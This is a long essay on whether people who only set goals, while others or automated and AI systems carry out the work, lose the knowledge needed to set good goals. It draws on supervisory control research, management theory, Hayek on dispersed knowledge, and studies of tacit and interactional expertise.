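# Whether supervisors who only set goals lose the understanding needed to set them well

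## Why might people who only set goals stop understanding the work?

In much work, one person, the goal-setter, decides what the work should achieve, and someone or something else does it: a subordinate, a contractor, a machine or, more recently, an AI system that can plan and act over many steps. Doing the work, including making all the small decisions along the way, is called execution. By the early 1980s, as computers took over the running of factories and much routine office work, psychologists and engineers were asking what happens to the people who still set the goals. They may go on choosing well, or they may gradually lose the understanding that made their choices good. Much of the disagreement is about how far people who lose the ability to do a task also lose the judgment to say what it should achieve, since a conductor who has not touched a violin in years can still hear that the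 violins are late.

Chemical plant operators who open and close valves and adjust machines by hand learn to tell from noise and vibration how a unit is running. When the plant automates and they become supervisors in a control room, they tend to lose this sense, according to the French Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* (2015), a study of 325 accidents that involved automatic control or the lack of it. They may no longer know the exact location of the component that a command starts. The effects of a command may reach the displays only hours after their shift ends, in which case they never find out whether it was a good one. They also tend to stop making rounds, because the control room has heating and coffee, while the unit is dirty and loud. A foreman at a French chemical site said in 2008 that "no one knows what'll happen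 when we hit the button."

The case shows how this detachment could come about, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm follows. The Ministry traced 173 of the accidents to errors of monitoring. In half of those, the operator failed to perceive a signal at all, mostly because the reading was not available. A little over a quarter were errors of interpretation, and the operator who has lost touch is only one of four types in that group.

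### Supervisory control

Engineers call the operator's new job supervisory control. The operator instructs and oversees an automatic system, which controls the process. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the record of a US National Research Council workshop, explain the term by analogy with a human staff, whose role a computer can take. A supervisor gives the staff general directives, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the supervisor.

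The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions. The supervisor plans, which includes setting subgoals under the goals already given, and teaches the computer the plan. The supervisor then monitors the computer as it carries out the plan, making small adjustments, and intervenes when the automatic controller has to be overridden. Finally, the supervisor learns from the experience in order to plan better. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short statement of the same scheme, lists diagnosing problems as a sixth function.

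These functions run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a fast inner loop. Intervening leads to new instructions after a moderate delay. Learning feeds back into planning only at long intervals, and this slow loop is the one that matters for goal-setting because nothing else corrects the planning. The chemical operator whose results arrive after he has gone home can still plan, instruct, watch and intervene, but he cannot connect a decision with its outcome, so he bases his next plan on the same picture of the plant as his last. Sheridan and Hennessy also describe an exchange between levels, in which goals and specifications pass down and information about resources and limitations passes up. A supervisor who no longer hears about the limitations may ask for what the plant cannot do. He may also never ask for something it could have done easily, which is harder to notice.

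### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, gives the classic account of why a supervisor's knowledge declines. Operators who work out for themselves how to control a plant learn a set of propositions about how the process may behave, which they use to generate strategies to try. The rest of the argument concerns what maintains this knowledge.

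Bainbridge argues that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on how well it worked. Classroom theory is not enough without practical exercises, because students lack a framework that makes the theory meaningful and don't learn to recall it as part of the task. People also need to keep using the knowledge, since how efficiently they retrieve it from long-term memory depends on how often they use it. As an example, she asks readers to think of a subject they passed an exam in at school and haven't thought about since.

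Understanding the work also requires knowing its current state. Operators in control of a process keep in mind the results of predictions and decisions they have already made about it, rather than raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has only been watching and must suddenly act has very little of this knowledge to use.

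The first people to monitor an automated plant were its former manual operators, who were, in Bainbridge's phrase, "riding on their skills". Later generations of operators cannot be expected to have the same skills. If that is right, an automated plant could run well for most of a working lifetime before anyone noticed that the skills were gone.

Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, and she describes her point about generations as "some concern", not a finding. Researchers have since measured parts of the loss. Interviews from the paper industry also fit her point closely. For *Memories of a Dying Industry*, Krebs (2017) interviewed men who had run very old machines at Frogmore Mill in England by touching the paper and listening to the vacuum boxes. One of them, Steve Fuller, went to South Africa to start up a huge new newsprint machine with the latest controls. He did well, having watched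 the machine being built and learned where nearly every pump and motor was, and he could still use some of what his senses had taught him. Another, Jim Patterson, described a start-up crew who had trained only on a computer. One night a thin spot showed on their screen. Patterson said anyone with a couple of years on a paper machine would have recognised a wire ridge, but the crew did not, and they did not leave the control room to look. They waited for the day shift, when an experienced man shut the plant down and changed the fabric. This is one anecdote, from a veteran with a craft to defend. Still, the difference between Fuller and the crew is what Bainbridge's argument predicts, because their controls were similar but only Fuller had earlier years of experience to draw on.

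Her own worry was about emergencies, when the operator has to take over from the automation but only someone already in control could do so. Her remedies, such as a short period of hands-on control in each shift or practice on a simulator, prepare the operator to take over.

### From takeover to goal-setting

Losing knowledge of the process matters even for people who will never take over the controls, because they also need it to choose goals. Bainbridge remarks in passing that an operator can generate successful new strategies for unusual situations only if he has adequate knowledge of the process, and this is the same knowledge that decays without use. Suppose a reactor malfunctions and the operator must choose between shutting it down and holding it at half load to save the batch. He is choosing a goal, and if his knowledge of the process has decayed, he has less to draw on for that choice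 as well as for operating the valves.

Only part of Bainbridge's argument applies to a board or a planning department. Her point about long-term knowledge still holds, but a feel for the current state of the process matters less because these groups seldom have to act within seconds. Bainbridge also grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Automation can even help with planning. She cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots on autopilot reported planning in less depth when the weather or other conditions around the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot had freed them to think.

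Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, had already raised this worry about planners. Three of the people she quotes from her field work in several large organisations talk about goals. A bank's regional auditor, who now received branch figures on a screen instead of travelling to the branches, said control was in some ways quicker, "but it's more difficult to define what you want." An analyst in a corporate planning department said top management had rarely thought the issues through well enough to criticise the department's computer models, so the model took the place of any vision. A bank manager said new staff, who had never seen the manual procedures, were starting to write programs that did not necessarily reflect "the spirit of the operation." These interview remarks are complaints about saying what the work is for, which Bainbridge's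 operators were not asked to do, but Zuboff did not measure whether anyone's plans got worse.

Set out in full, the claim about goal-setters is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Good goals need situated knowledge, that is, knowledge of the particular conditions in which the work happens, which people gain by being in them.
2. That knowledge comes mainly from execution.
3. Reports cannot replace it.
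4. In people who stop executing it fades, and their successors never gain it.
5. So control becomes nominal: the goal-setter keeps the formal authority to decide but lacks the knowledge to decide otherwise than the executor proposes.

Each of these can be denied, and by people with something to say for themselves.

Premise 1 conflicts with an old view of management. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises Peter Drucker's account, in which a manager who delegates a complex task specifies goals and constraints beforehand, leaves the subordinate alone, and assesses the performance afterwards. The subordinate supplies the local detail. A defender of the premise can point to the Ministry's accident files, where programming flaws made up 20% of the root causes. The Ministry often traced these flaws to outside suppliers who had understood the specifications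 poorly or knew too little about the process and its risks. This is evidence that someone between the person setting the goal and the equipment must know the plant, but it does not show that the person at the top must.

Premise 2 looks too strong, because Fuller learned the layout of the South African machine by watching its construction, before anyone had run it. Sheridan and Hennessy suggest that a computer that keeps a plant's operating history can also help operators learn, from other people's experience as well as their own, and can run a model forward to show what would happen if they changed something. Bainbridge would probably reply that Fuller could make sense of what he saw because he had already spent years at a machine.

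The best evidence against premise 3 also comes from Zuboff, in a later book. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review of her *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, highlights her claim that computers both automate and "informate", meaning that they turn a company's many activities into a text that everyone there could in principle read. Some of the workers she interviewed came to understand better what they and their companies were doing. Others had learned to rely on the screen so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it showed up on the screen. Both groups had the data, so the difference may lie in what they already knew when they read it, or in whether managers were willing to teach, which Zuboff thought they mostly were not.

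Premise 4 does not always hold. Bainbridge would agree, since her remedies assume that practice can maintain the knowledge. Others could accept the loss but question whether it matters. An article on medical training in the newsletter samirgrovermd accepts that some skills will almost certainly die out where a safe automated solution exists, and argues that the important question is which ones to let go. For people who set goals, the answer depends on which skills their judgment relied on, and nobody can tell that from a list of tasks.

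Baum and colleagues, who write about AI agents, would resist this conclusion. They think watching an agent closely defeats the purpose of having one, so supervision should mainly consist of planning and teaching before the agent acts and learning afterwards, the two ends of Sheridan's list. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She cannot approve each reply, but she can set rules, values and conditions under which the agent must come back to her, inspect what it did, and revise the rules. Baum and colleagues consider this real control, exercised at a different time. But they also caution that, while a supervisor can learn something by asking a human subordinate whether he sees why something matters, she can't reliably do the same with an AI agent. She therefore has to write down what she would otherwise have left to shared understanding,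 which she can do only if she knows it.

The argument also has a gap. Premises 1 to 4, if true, imply that a detached goal-setter will choose badly, but not that her control is nominal, since someone who orders the wrong thing and gets it has still controlled the outcome. The conclusion also requires that a person who can no longer judge a proposal will accept it by default, which is a claim about behaviour that needs its own evidence. Zuboff's planning analyst, who saw top management rely on the model instead of thinking for itself, provides a little. Bad goals and nominal control are therefore separate dangers, and an organisation could suffer either without the other.

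### Three kinds of loss

Premise 4 also treats losses that affect different people as one. Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person once had, because a machine or someone else now exercises it. Bainbridge's experienced operator could once bring the process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but after a period of monitoring he may set it swinging around the target like a beginner. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire the ability at all, because the work that used to teach it is now done elsewhere. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) applies both terms to clinicians who work with AI, along with "mis-skilling", in which the AI's errors or biases reinforce wrong behaviour. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same failure to learn as "upskilling inhibition".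 If the system keeps supplying the answer, the trainee never works through the hard cases that build diagnostic judgment.

People can also lose understanding without forgetting anything, if the work changes and they don't update their picture of it. The Ministry's accident study has a category for operators who are unfamiliar with a process because it has just been automated or modernised. Their experience is of the old plant, so they can no longer rely on it directly.

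Deskilling, never-skilling and staleness are not equally bad for goal-setting. A paper-maker who has lost some of his feel for paper still knows roughly how much a thin spot matters, so deskilling may take away the ability to do the work but leave the judgment. Never-skilling threatens both, at least in trades where people learned them in the same years. Frogmore had no formal apprenticeship, and it took a man seven to ten years on the shop floor to be able to feel the quality of what he was making. Staleness can take away the judgment but leave the ability. A manager who came up through the plant twenty years ago may still be able to run the machine he trained on, but practicing on it would teach him nothing about the one he now sets targets for. He is also the person least likely to suspect a problem, because he once did the work.

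## Can goals be set well without knowing how they are carried out?

The manager's twenty-year-old knowledge of the plant is a problem only if setting targets depends on knowing the plant as it is now. Premise 1 is that it does, but a good deal of writing on management and decision-making assumes otherwise.

The case for separating goals from methods rests on the difference between values and techniques. Engineering facts alone can't settle how much output a company should give up for safety, because that depends on what its owners, workers and neighbours care about. Once they have decided, reaching the goal is a technical matter, and the people who do the work usually know more about it. Drucker's view of delegation, presented as management by objectives in *The Practice of Management* (1954), relies on this division. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney argued in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992)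 that people should also work out their values before they consider their options. People who start from the available options tend to pick the least bad one, whereas people who first ask what they care about may think of something better. Keeney separates fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which they want because they lead to something else. He tells them apart by asking why each one matters.

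Distance from the work may even help, because someone who does a job every day may find it hard to imagine the company without that job. Marianne Jelinek argued that true policy direction becomes possible only when management is "no longer wholly immersed in the details" of the task. Henry Mintzberg quotes her book in *Rethinking Strategic Planning* (1994) in order to attack it.

But neither Drucker nor Keeney recommended setting goals without knowing how they are carried out. Drucker approved of a practice in which managers wrote to their boss twice a year, setting out the boss's objectives and their own as they saw them, and listing what the boss did that hindered them. Keeney's techniques for finding out what people value include showing them alternatives and asking what makes one better than another.

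### A call centre's target

Suppose the manager of a call centre wants callers to get help without long queues, and tells the staff to average 4 minutes a call. Nine calls in ten are simple and take 3 minutes each, while the tenth takes 20. Ten calls therefore take 47 minutes, and the staff have to save 7 minutes to meet the target. They could take about 47 seconds off each simple call, which is already short, or cut the hard call to 13 minutes. If they cut the hard call, the centre meets its target, but one caller in ten goes away without an answer.

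The target's success depends on those callers giving up. If they all rang back and got another 13 minutes each, every hundred callers would make 110 calls and take 530 minutes of staff time, compared with 470 before the target, and the average call would rise to 4.8 minutes.

Someone who had taken calls would know that the centre does two different jobs, and that the last seven minutes of a hard call may be when the caller gets help. She would probably have set a different goal, such as solving the problem in the first call, with a time target for simple calls only. The manager's mistake was in his choice of proxy measure (a number that stands in for something harder to measure), not in his values. Keeney's question, why short calls matter, would have helped him somewhat. He would have answered that they shorten the queue, and he might then have thought of other ways to shorten it, but he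 still would not have known that there were two kinds of call. He could have learned that from a chart of call lengths without taking any calls himself, but the chart would not have shown what happens in the last seven minutes of a hard call.

### Values that depend on their price

The philosopher John Dewey thought that ends change as people learn what the means involve. His *Theory of valuation* (1939) retells Charles Lamb's story about the discovery of roast pork, in which people who have tasted pigs burnt in a house fire go on burning down houses whenever they want more. Dewey says this would not be absurd if ends had the same value whatever the means. In his account, a wish becomes an end worth pursuing only after the person has appraised it, including what achieving it would require. The commentator McDonald quotes him as saying that the measure of how much someone values an end is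 "the care he devotes to obtaining and using the means". By that measure, a call-centre manager who says that every caller matters but won't pay for 20-minute calls values those callers less than he thinks, though he may never have found out that he had to choose.

Some wants seem to come before any knowledge of means. A sick person wants to be well before hearing about treatments, and Eames, another commentator, asks whether Dewey ever explained how such an immediate liking connects with the thinking that follows it. Similarly, the villagers in Lamb's story were right to like pork, even though they burned down houses to roast it. Dewey's argument therefore works better for deciding how much to want something than for deciding whether to want it at all.

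In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) makes a related argument about officials. He imagines an administrator who starts making inflation policy by ranking the relevant values, including full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings. Lindblom thought such a ranking would not be enough, because the administrator has to know how much of one value to give up for another, which varies from case to case. An official who must rehouse tenants from tenements due for demolition wants to empty the buildings promptly, but also to find people suitable homes and avoid friction with their new neighbours. He probably can't say in general how many weeks of delay a better flat is worth, but he can say which of two actual schemes he prefers, and in choosing one he settles his values and his policy together. Officials also remember which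 steps came before, a point that Travelwest's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)* relays to transport planners. An outsider without that history may talk intelligently about traffic control and still seem to the official to be missing the point.

Part of this argument only describes what organisations do. Banfield (1959), in *Ends and Means in Planning*, likewise found that they mostly decide opportunistically and seldom weigh alternatives carefully, but he was contrasting this with how planning should be done. Officials who mix up ends and means might do better if they separated them. Lindblom's point about trade-offs is harder to dismiss because Keeney accepts it too. Keeney warned against ranking objectives without saying how much of each is at stake. Both sides therefore agree that priorities depend on what the options would deliver, but officials can know that without knowing how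 to do the work themselves.

Horst Rittel, who taught design, and Melvin Webber, who taught city planning, thought that even stating a problem could depend on the solution. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they called problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems like those in chess, and argued that wicked problems have no definitive description. Someone who hopes to cure poverty through schooling has to study schools, while someone who hopes to cure it through jobs has to study employers, so they end up describing different problems. Wicked problems also have no rule for when to stop working on them. A chess player can tell when she has found checkmate, but planners stop when the money runs out or when they decide the result is good enough.

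If Rittel and Webber are right, a goal-setter who fully states a wicked goal in advance has already assumed a solution, perhaps without noticing. The call-centre manager did this when he treated long queues as a problem of long calls. But many goals aren't wicked. For example, a customer can order ten thousand standard-size bolts without visiting the factory.

### Detached strategists

Mintzberg criticized strategic planning in the corporate head office, by which he meant a formal, step-by-step procedure in which senior managers and their planners think and everyone else carries out the result. He called the belief that this can work the fallacy of detachment. He wrote that a forest looks like a green carpet from a helicopter, and that even timber company managers have to get down and look at individual trees. He also argued that people act in order to think. They try things, and the experiments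 that work gradually become a strategy. A firm that separates thinking from doing loses this way of learning.

Mintzberg thought detached managers were more likely to make no strategy than a bad one. Executives without a strategy have little basis for challenging what their planners or divisions propose, so the problem is closer to nominal control than to bad goal-setting. He thought a visionary leader could avoid it by managing many of the details personally, or the people who do the work could turn their own experiments into strategy. In the second case, someone in the firm must know the work, but perhaps not the chief executive, which is close to what Drucker wanted.

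Mintzberg's evidence is uneven. Jack Welch scrapped General Electric's planning system, the best known in America, when he took over in the early 1980s, and Mintzberg says that researchers tried in many studies to prove that planning benefits companies, and never did. Both count against formal planning, but they don't show that detachment made it fail. Mintzberg gives two other reasons for the failure: planning needs forecasts that nobody can make, and analysis cannot produce new ideas.

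The planning school did not always recommend detachment either. George Steiner, one of its most prolific writers, surveyed several hundred companies, most of them large. His ten main pitfalls included top managers assuming that they can delegate planning to a planner and companies failing to involve their line managers. Peter Lorange, however, wrote that the chief executive should typically not be deeply involved.

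Igor Ansoff, whose book *Corporate Strategy* (1965) helped popularize strategic planning, answered an earlier version of Mintzberg's attack. In *Critique of Henry Mintzberg's 'The design school'*, Ansoff (1991) called Mintzberg's method deficient and said that his claims did not fit what firms were doing. He also argued that learning by trial suits a firm whose surroundings change more slowly than it can respond. When they change faster, the lessons arrive too late, so the firm has to think before it acts. This limits premise 1, because close knowledge of a product that customers are about to abandon is little help in choosing the next one. But it doesn't show that managers can think well about a business they don't know. *Perspectives in Strategy* (2026), in the management journal *Strategic Change*, still presented the dispute as unresolved.

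### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a small study of people grading AI output, came closer to observing goals as they changed. The researchers gave nine software practitioners a tool for writing automatic tests of the output of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. All nine already used such models in working products. The task was to pick out the named entities in 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, marked outputs good or bad while the tool built tests to match, and thought aloud as they worked. Sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes.

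Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not thought of, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, at first failed any answer with an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift and conclude that people cannot completely settle their criteria before looking at outputs.

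The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and experienced, and that participants had little time to repeat the process. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were changing them in response to the outputs. Yet eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised that criteria a model had drafted from the written instructions reflected what they wanted, so it was possible to state much of the standard in advance. The change from "all" to "most" is also ambiguous. The two participants may have discovered what they really wanted, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could manage, in which case the model, as executor, was helping to set the goal. Participants only read results and never picked out entities by hand, so the study supports a version of premise 1 in which goal-setters have to see the results, whether or not they could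 have produced them.

Later work suggests that some parts of a standard change more than others. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024 and covered only models that had not changed. The share of votes rejecting both answers averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, among returning voters as well as newcomers. In 2024, when most people voted, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. People had become stricter about what was good enough without changing their view of which answer was better. Chen and colleagues think this was because better models had raised people's expectations.

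Priorities also held steady in another setting. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate a set of AI-generated research ideas, including one they rated twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their second scores agreed only moderately with their first. The average score moved by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance, and the relative weight they gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria stayed stable. But the researchers were active in the fields they were judging, which may be why their priorities were stable. A goal-setter without that practice might be less steady.

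Seeing more output doesn't always improve people's criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators graded language-model answers over three rounds. Throughout, they tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. They also merged detailed criteria into a few general impressions. Someone who has had to track down references for her own work would have more reason to check those in a model's answer.

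### Which parts of a goal depend on the work

Premise 1 is too broad, because some parts of a goal depend on knowing the work more than others do. Final values depend on it least. The call-centre manager didn't have to take calls to know that callers should get help.

Priorities depend more on knowing how the work is carried out. A manager who puts helping callers above speed has decided very little until he knows how many extra minutes it takes to solve a hard problem. But he doesn't have to take calls himself to learn this if someone who does can tell him.

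Supervisors can set some constraints without knowing the work, such as a rule against lying to callers. Others would occur only to someone who can imagine the shortcuts staff might take. For example, a person who has seen how easily staff can improve their average call time by ending calls early would see the point of a rule that they stay on the line until the caller agrees the problem is solved. Doing the work is a good way to find out about these shortcuts.

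Targets require the most knowledge of the work, because every number is based on assumptions about how the work varies and where time can be saved. The 4-minute average, for example, was based on the assumption that calls were much alike.

A goal's stopping point, the level at which a result is good enough, depends on what is currently possible. A manager who answered calls when the hard ones took 20 minutes may keep accepting 20 after better software has made 10 possible. Recent results probably matter more than old experience of the job when setting a stopping point. Chatbot Arena's visitors became stricter just by using the models, though probably few of them had ever built one.

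## How much of what the work teaches can be reported upward?

Someone who took calls could have told the call-centre manager nearly everything he needed to know, including what happens in the last seven minutes of a hard call. If most work is like that, a goal-setter can leave it to others and rely on their reports. That would contradict premises 2 and 3, which are that the knowledge comes mainly from doing the work and that reports cannot replace it.

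### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known argument for premise 3, though he was writing about whole economies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he asked whether one central authority could plan production as well as many separate firms. He granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But people at work also know about particular circumstances, such as a machine that is standing idle or a surplus stock that could fill a gap in supplies. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living from cargo ships that would otherwise sail empty or half full. This kind of knowledge is easy to understand, but it is scattered among many people and soon goes out of date, so a ministry would probably learn about a half-empty ship only after it had sailed.

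Hayek argued that statistics don't solve the problem because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways that may matter. A report of 400 empty freight wagons is equally accurate whether they are beside the mine or 300 miles away. Totals also change less than the details beneath them, and Hayek thought this led economists to underestimate how much daily adjustment is needed to keep production steady. He concluded that a planner must find some way to leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot."

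The man on the spot, however, knows little about anyone else's circumstances. Hayek's solution was prices. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises. Manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes more expensive too, and the adjustment spreads. Few of these people know what happened, and they don't need to. Hayek compared them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

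A price shows how much of one thing people must give up to get another, which is much of what a goal-setter needs to set priorities. It doesn't show why the price is high or low, which he may need to know to choose a new goal. A firm can decide how much tin to buy this month without knowing why tin is expensive. But to decide whether to build a factory for tin-free cans, it needs to know whether the miners are on strike or the mine is exhausted.

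### Organisations without prices

Subordinates in a company or an army don't sell their work to their superiors at a market price, so superiors have to learn about its trade-offs in some other way. Often a subordinate reports them, as when a call-centre team leader tells a manager how many more minutes it takes to solve a hard problem. Unlike a trader, who can lose money by quoting the wrong price, a team leader who says nine minutes when the truth is seven gains two minutes of slack.

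Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who defended socialist planning, proposed in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that a planning board set prices and instruct factory managers to take them as given and produce by the cheapest method. The board would raise a good's price if it ran short and lower it if stocks piled up, without knowing anything about idle machines or half-empty ships. A hospital director does something similar when she moves staff to whichever clinic has the longest queue. Hayek replied in a 1940 article that such a board would react too slowly, and that firms build ships and much machinery to order, leaving no stock to watch. The second objection matters for goal-setters because many of their most important choices are also one-offs.

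Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), where he said he would now put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. This does not answer Hayek's 1945 argument that planners never receive the numbers to put in the equations.

A better reply is that computers can also collect what people on the spot know. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) predict that AI will lead to larger firms and less autonomy for local managers, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with this. Goldfarb's comment on their work, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, explains that in their model headquarters can obtain local knowledge that it could previously use only by letting local people decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralisation could weaken the incentive to invest in human capital.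 If so, headquarters might collect what local managers know but leave the next generation with less reason to learn it.

### Unsaid, unsayable and hidden

Knowledge may stay at the bottom of an organisation because nobody has thought to mention it, nobody can put it into words, or somebody would rather keep it quiet.

Most of the knowledge in Hayek's examples could be put into words but hasn't been. An operator could report an idle machine in one sentence, but he doesn't know who would want to hear about it, and his superiors don't know to ask. Even if the report arrives, it may no longer be useful. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott used the Greek word metis for the practical knowledge people acquire by dealing with changing local conditions. One of his examples is the advice, supposedly given by Squanto to European settlers in New England, to plant maize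 when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. This advice is easy to repeat, but an official who wanted a single instruction for a whole region would probably turn it into a date. In a cold spring that date would be too early, whereas the oak leaves would come out late along with everything else.

Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people show it in what they do but cannot fully put it into words. Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually can't say how. The paper-makers at Frogmore Mill, who judged paper by touch, had this kind of knowledge.

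Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle to goal-setting than it may seem, because people can report judgements they can't explain. A paper-maker can tell his manager that a batch is poor even if he can't say how he knows. His verdict is enough for her to decide whether to ship the batch, but it doesn't help her predict what he would think of a grade of paper the mill has never made.

People also hide information they could easily report. Joseph Berliner, who interviewed former Soviet managers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), found that they knowingly understated what their factories could produce, because a manager who revealed spare capacity could expect a higher target.

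A supervisor sees the same gap in a report whether his subordinates hid something, forgot to mention it, or couldn't put it into words. If he mistakes concealment for forgetfulness, he may send out a longer form, which also shows his subordinates what he plans to measure. He would do better to find a source with no reason to hide the answer, or to stop punishing people for giving it. Asking more questions does help when people just forgot to mention something. For tacit knowledge, he may have to go and watch the work, or let the person who has the knowledge decide.

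### What five levels do to a report

A report loses more information as it passes through more people. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) used the way losses compound between levels of management to explain why firms can't grow indefinitely. In the simplest version, each level passes on a fraction *a* of what matters, so *n* passes deliver *a*ⁿ. If each level passes on 90%, 59% arrives after five passes. At 80% a level, only 33% arrives. Removing two of the five passes would raise the 59% to 73%, about the same gain as if each level passed on 94% instead of 90%.

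This arithmetic assumes that each level loses a little information at random. But if everyone expects the boss to prefer good news, every level drops unfavorable facts, and what reaches the top is slanted as well as incomplete. The model also assumes that people agree on what matters. A middle manager judges that largely by the goals she has received from above. If those goals are mistaken, she may in good faith filter out the facts that would show it.

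In other ways the model understates how much the goal-setter learns. A level of management can add information, as when an area manager hears the same odd complaint from four branches and notices a pattern that no single branch could see. The goal-setter may also have more than one source. If customers' complaints reached him by a separate route that also delivered 59% of what mattered, and its losses were unrelated to those in the official reports, he would receive 83% from the two together.

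Subordinates' behaviour also depends on how their superiors check on them. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, showed that the number of levels in a firm may limit its size if employees can tell when they are being monitored, but not if they can't. Their model is about how hard people work, but the same reasoning suggests that unannounced visits would discourage people from hiding things. Such visits would help less with tacit knowledge, since an inspector at a paper mill still can't feel what the paper-maker feels.

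### Learning a craft by talking about it

The argument so far rests on premise 2, that the knowledge starts with the people who do the work, and concerns how much of it others can receive. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think others can receive nearly all the understanding, though not the ability to do the work. From the mid-1990s, Collins spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. He did no physics but found he could hold technical conversations with them. He called this ability interactional expertise, a fluent understanding of a practice gained through long conversation with practitioners. Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that this understanding can be as good as practitioners' own for making technical judgements.

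They illustrate this with an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already shown that the noise was low enough, so the full-size machines only had to be longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the larger machines would need to have enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it could introduce new noise, though he thought dealing with that would be hard work rather than a fundamental problem.

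A goal-setter should be able to ask this sort of question before spending $100 million. Collins could ask it partly because he had listened to people who disagreed with Barish. He drew on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist and then cited the project's previous director. Someone who had spent as many years talking only to Barish might not have known there was a dispute. Collins also accepted that the decision and the responsibility for it should stay with Barish.

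### The imitation games

Collins and Evans tested the idea with a variant of the Turing test. A judge sends written questions to a fellow member of some group and to an outsider who pretends to belong, then tries to tell which is which. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006), colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives, passed as people with normal colour vision. Collins also took a similar test, in which he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered seven questions about the field and nine other physicists compared their answers. Seven of the nine could not tell who was who, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

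The researchers then looked for the limits of the effect by testing people who had been blind since early childhood. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, quote a sighted judge who asked how accurately someone can see whether a tennis ball has touched the line. A blind participant pretending to be sighted replied that players are not usually level with the line, and that even a line judge couldn't see a gap of 1 millimetre. Blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, presumably because few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people.

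A stricter experiment gave less encouraging results. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges marked each of the 32 descriptions as genuine or faked. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means an unbiased judge would be right about 69% of the time, sighted judges scored 0.67 at spotting blind pretenders. The researchers had expected them to do no better than chance. A lifetime among sighted people had not made the blind participants' descriptions convincing.

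The judges included 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, with an average of 13 years in the profession. Like an engaged supervisor, they know the practice well and talk to the people who live it. They scored 0.68 at spotting sighted people who were pretending to be blind, compared with 0.94 for blind judges and 0.44 for other sighted judges. Their lead over the other sighted judges was small enough to be due to chance. The blind people's descriptions were also nearly twice as long as the faked ones, so some judges may have been responding to length. Arsal and colleagues still conclude that people can acquire tacit knowledge by immersion in a group, but their best evidence, that people without much immersion fail, doesn't show that people with it succeed. They didn't ask the specialists to pretend to be blind, which would have been a more direct test.

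### Talk and judgment

Passing as an expert is also different from judging well. The organisers of Collins's test banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to hide their style. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, objects that mathematics is central to the work, which an experimental gravitational-wave physicist confirmed to the reviewer. The reviewer would rather have a paper in the field refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could pass the test. If the reviewer is right, a goal-setter who once did related work may judge better than one who has only talked with the people doing it, even if the former sounds less fluent.

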